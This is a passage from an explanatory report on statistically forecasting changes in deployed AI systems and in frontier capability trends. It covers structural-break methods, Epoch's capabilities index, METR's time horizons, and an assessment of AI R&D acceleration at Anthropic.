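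Forecasts of the next change are also uncertain when only a few past changes are known. If changes occur independently at a constant rate of λ a year, the chance of at least one in the next quarter is 1 − exp(−λ/4). Two changes in one year suggest a rate of two a year, which gives a 39% chance of a change in the next quarter, but the 95% interval around that estimate is very wide.

| Changes in the record | Yearly rates compatible with it | Chance of a change next quarter |
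|---|---|---|
| None in one year | 0 to 3.0 | 0% to 53% |
| 2 in one year | 0.24 to 7.2 | 6% to 84% |
| 20 in ten years | 1.2 to 3.1 | 26% to 54% |

(The first row uses a one-sided limit.) Even ten years of data would leave a lot of uncertainty, and no AI chat service has a record that long.

These intervals account only for random variation in the number of past changes and assume a constant rate. Like release-week priors, they become outdated when a provider changes its release practices, and a forecaster could not predict that from the past count. A forecaster could try to estimate how often the rate itself changes, but would need a record with several different rates, each lasting long enough to measure.

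### When older data still help

The economists Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann showed in a 2007 paper on choosing estimation windows that discarding all the data from before a break can make forecasts worse. The older data bias the forecast towards the old level, but they also reduce the noise, and just after a break the noise may be the bigger problem.

The trade-off is easy to calculate for a simple average. Suppose there are *m* scores from before a shift of size Δ and *n* scores from after it, all with variance σ². The expected squared error in the estimate of the new level is

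- σ²/n, using only the new scores
- (mΔ/(n + m))² + σ²/(n + m), using all the scores equally

Keeping all the old data gives a smaller mean squared error than using only the new data if the shift Δ is smaller than the standard error of the before-after difference. This condition is Δ² < σ²(1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the numbers of observations before and after the change and σ² is the variance of each observation.

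With 350 trials a week, six weeks of scores before a fall and one week after, the standard error of the estimated fall is 2.9 points. If the true fall is 2 points, averaging all seven weeks equally estimates the current score with a typical error of 2.0 points, compared with 2.65 for the new week alone. If the fall is 4 points, the equal average is worse than the new week alone, but a weighted average is better than both. The best weight for the old scores is then 29%, which reduces the typical error to 2.2 points. After five more weeks, the best weight drops to 6%.

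In practice the forecaster doesn't know the size of the shift or its exact date. Pesaran and Timmermann therefore also considered averaging the forecasts from many window lengths, which avoids relying on a single estimated date.

Data from before the break can also help estimate what the break did not affect, such as the usual noise or a daily cycle. After a rollback, scores from before the fault are probably a better guide than scores from during it. A regime-switching model uses the data from all earlier normal periods to estimate the normal level.

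With Davide Pettenuzzo, Pesaran and Timmermann also developed a forecasting method that allows for new breaks during the forecast period. It uses a hierarchical model of past regimes, rather than of systems, to predict what a new regime might look like. Its forecast intervals are more realistic than those that assume the current regime will last, but it has the usual weakness of hierarchical models when there are only two or three past regimes.

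### Testing whether forecasts have broken down

Forecast errors can also reveal past changes. In 2009, Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi proposed a test that splits a record in two, fits a forecasting model to the first part and uses it to predict the second. The surprise loss is each squared error in the second part minus the average squared error in the first. If the average surprise loss is too large to be chance, the forecasts have broken down.

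Perron and Yamamoto (2018), in *Testing for Changes in Forecasting Performance*, point out that comparing forecast losses before and after a chosen split date only tests for a change in average loss at that date. The test works best when the split falls on the true break. Otherwise it can lose power, and for some splits it is even less likely to detect a larger change than a smaller one.

They therefore recommend searching over dates. Their double sup-Wald test tries a range of splits and, for each one, looks for the biggest change in average loss within the second part. This divides the record into three stretches, so a temporary fault is less likely to cancel itself out. Another test uses the losses from both parts and allows up to five changes. Only these two tests became more powerful as the change grew in every process they simulated.

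They also found that the best forecasting method is the worst at detecting a past change. Suppose the pass rate in the weekly example falls by 4 points, and a forecaster predicts each score from a four-week average. A fixed window keeps using the same four weeks from before the fall, while a rolling window always uses the latest four.

| Week | Expected squared error, fixed window | Expected squared error, rolling window |
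|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| First week after | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Second | 24.8 | 17.8 |
| Third | 24.8 | 12.8 |
| Fourth | 24.8 | 9.8 |
| Fifth and later | 24.8 | 8.8 |

The rolling forecast adapts to the new level, so it soon becomes more accurate, but adapting also removes the evidence of a change. The fixed window is therefore better for an investigator looking for a past change.

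A breakdown doesn't always mean that the forecasting model is wrong. Perron and Yamamoto note that errors also grow when the data become noisier, so an AI system whose scores become more erratic around the same average would fail this test. A forecasting model that fits the first part of the record too closely will also have larger errors in the second part, even if nothing has changed, and Perron and Yamamoto suggest a correction for this.

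### Epoch's capability index after April 2024

Two well-documented trend breaks in AI show how well a rate estimated in hindsight predicts later data. Both are in trends that track the frontier, the best model available at each date. These trends compare successive models, mostly from different companies, so the breaks are not evidence that any deployed service changed.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, of which 17 set a new record. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines and tried 5,000 dates for the point where they meet. The best fit put that point at 8 April 2024, when growth rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year.

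The speed-up is better established than its date. The two-line fit beat a single line in 80% to 90% of resampled datasets, depending on the criterion, but the 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Growth after the breakpoint was between 1.3 and 3.1 times as fast as before. Epoch AI did not compare the two-line fit with a smooth exponential curve, and its paper *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that real accelerations may be more continuous than a single breakpoint.

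The April date may also result from forcing the lines to meet. In a later analysis with data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models have advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, while other models advanced by 6 points a year. The reasoning line starts almost 5 points above the other. Extended backwards, it crosses the other line around February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning models came out. A sudden jump in September could therefore look like a gradual acceleration that began in the spring.

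A forecaster in April 2024 would have had little warning that top scores were about to rise faster. GPT-4 Turbo then held the record at 127.3 points. At the earlier growth rate, the record would have reached about 138 by August 2025, but GPT-5 scored 150 that month. In June 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was only about 1 point above the old trend, far less than the uncertainty in the scores. The change was easy to see by December, when OpenAI's o1 was 9 points above the trend.

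The new rate has since predicted the public frontier well. Gemini 3 Pro led the index on 18 November 2025 with 153.1 points on the later version of the scale. At the new rate of 15.5 points a year, the top score would have reached 161.7 by 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5. The old rate would have given 157.7, below the 90% interval for Fable 5's score. This comparison slightly favours the faster rate because it ends on a day with a new record. On 1 September the record was still 162.5, while Epoch's later trend line had reached about 165.2.

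Even if the trend continues, the forecast is imprecise. For a record-setting model released on 3 September 2026, Epoch's 90% prediction interval ran from 162.0 to 170.8 points, a range equal to about seven and a half months of progress. The interval allows for scatter around a straight line and uncertainty about its slope, but not for another break in the trend.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested forecasts more directly. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record, measured how well each curve predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated this. On three of four measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models described the data best, but several accelerating curves did about as well. One of the eight curves, a hyperbola, reaches infinity at a finite date. Curves that fit the past almost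 equally well can therefore give very different long-range forecasts.

The fourth measure, based on a test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may have been too little to detect a real acceleration. The other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers. Epoch warns that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

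### METR's task horizons

METR's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Epoch's analysis found that the horizon's growth sped up by 40% in October 2024. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a LessWrong post, uses a piecewise fit that dates the faster growth to February or March 2024. It therefore questions whether chain-of-thought reasoning caused the change, since o1-preview didn't come out until September. The early date could result from forcing the fitted lines to meet, but the post notes that several models without such reasoning also follow the faster trend.

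The values in Epoch's data can test the faster rate on a later model.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | October 2024 | 30 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 137 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes |

The horizon doubled about every eight months from the first model to the second, and about every four months from the second to the third. Extrapolating from GPT-5 to the release date of Opus 4.5 gives 245 minutes at the faster rate and 188 minutes at the slower one. The measured horizon of 289 minutes is closer to the faster forecast, but its interval runs from 109 to 1,225 minutes and includes both forecasts, so we can't tell from this one result which rate was right.

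Long horizons are hard to measure because few test tasks are long enough. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's January 2026 update increased the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31. By May 2026, METR was saying that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. If a model's true horizon is far beyond the test's range, evaluators can't tell from its result whether growth has continued at the fitted rate, sped up or slowed down.

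### A further acceleration that few expected

In November 2026 METR reported another possible break, this time in the scores of Anthropic's models alone. Its main estimate, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that these scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate uses Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index and includes unreleased models.

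Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look faster. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

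Few observers had forecast such a large change. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Thezvi also concedes that one could read the public models alone as showing a single jump followed by the old rate. That may be why Epoch's public trend looked steady until June. An outsider who used that trend to forecast the public frontier correctly could still have been wrong about what was happening inside Anthropic.

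METR was also more confident about the past than about the future. Infobae reports that METR saw no major obstacles to further progress over the next 12 months but said it had no confidence in that conclusion. Its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment.

### Changes with a known date

Published schedules are the best basis for forecasting changes in a deployed model. If a provider announces a retirement date for a model, users can be nearly certain that the system answering them will change by then. Anthropic's retirement of Claude 3 Haiku from its API in April 2026 was a scheduled change of this kind. No one could have predicted it from the model's earlier scores, because an unchanged model can perform as usual until its last day.

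A regime-switching model can include information such as release announcements. EViews' *User's Guide*, the manual for a statistics program, contrasts Hamilton's original model, which has constant switching probabilities, with 1994 models by Diebold, Lee and Weinbach and by Filardo, in which the probabilities vary with other data. If the chance of a behaviour shift is 5% in an ordinary month and 40% in a month with an announced release, the chance of at least one shift in a quarter is 14% without a release and 46% with one. The difference comes entirely from the announcement, so it doesn't show that the scores have any predictive value.

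Providers can postpone scheduled releases, and a schedule doesn't include the accidental faults that caused most of the incidents described earlier. Users also can't tell from a date how large the change will be or whether it will leave them better or worse off. If the successor model is already available, they can find out by running it on their old tasks before the switch, which is usually more reliable than forecasting from the old model's scores.

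The scores can help forecast a slow decline that is already under way, because its recent slope is some guide to next month's level. Predicting the start of a new decline is much harder. Katz advises backtesting a retraining rule on both known disruptions and quiet periods, and the same check would suit a forecasting method. A forecaster who claims that past scores predict new changes should compare, on later data, forecasts based on the schedule alone, the scores alone and both together. With only two changes a year, it would take several years to find out whether the scores improve the forecasts.
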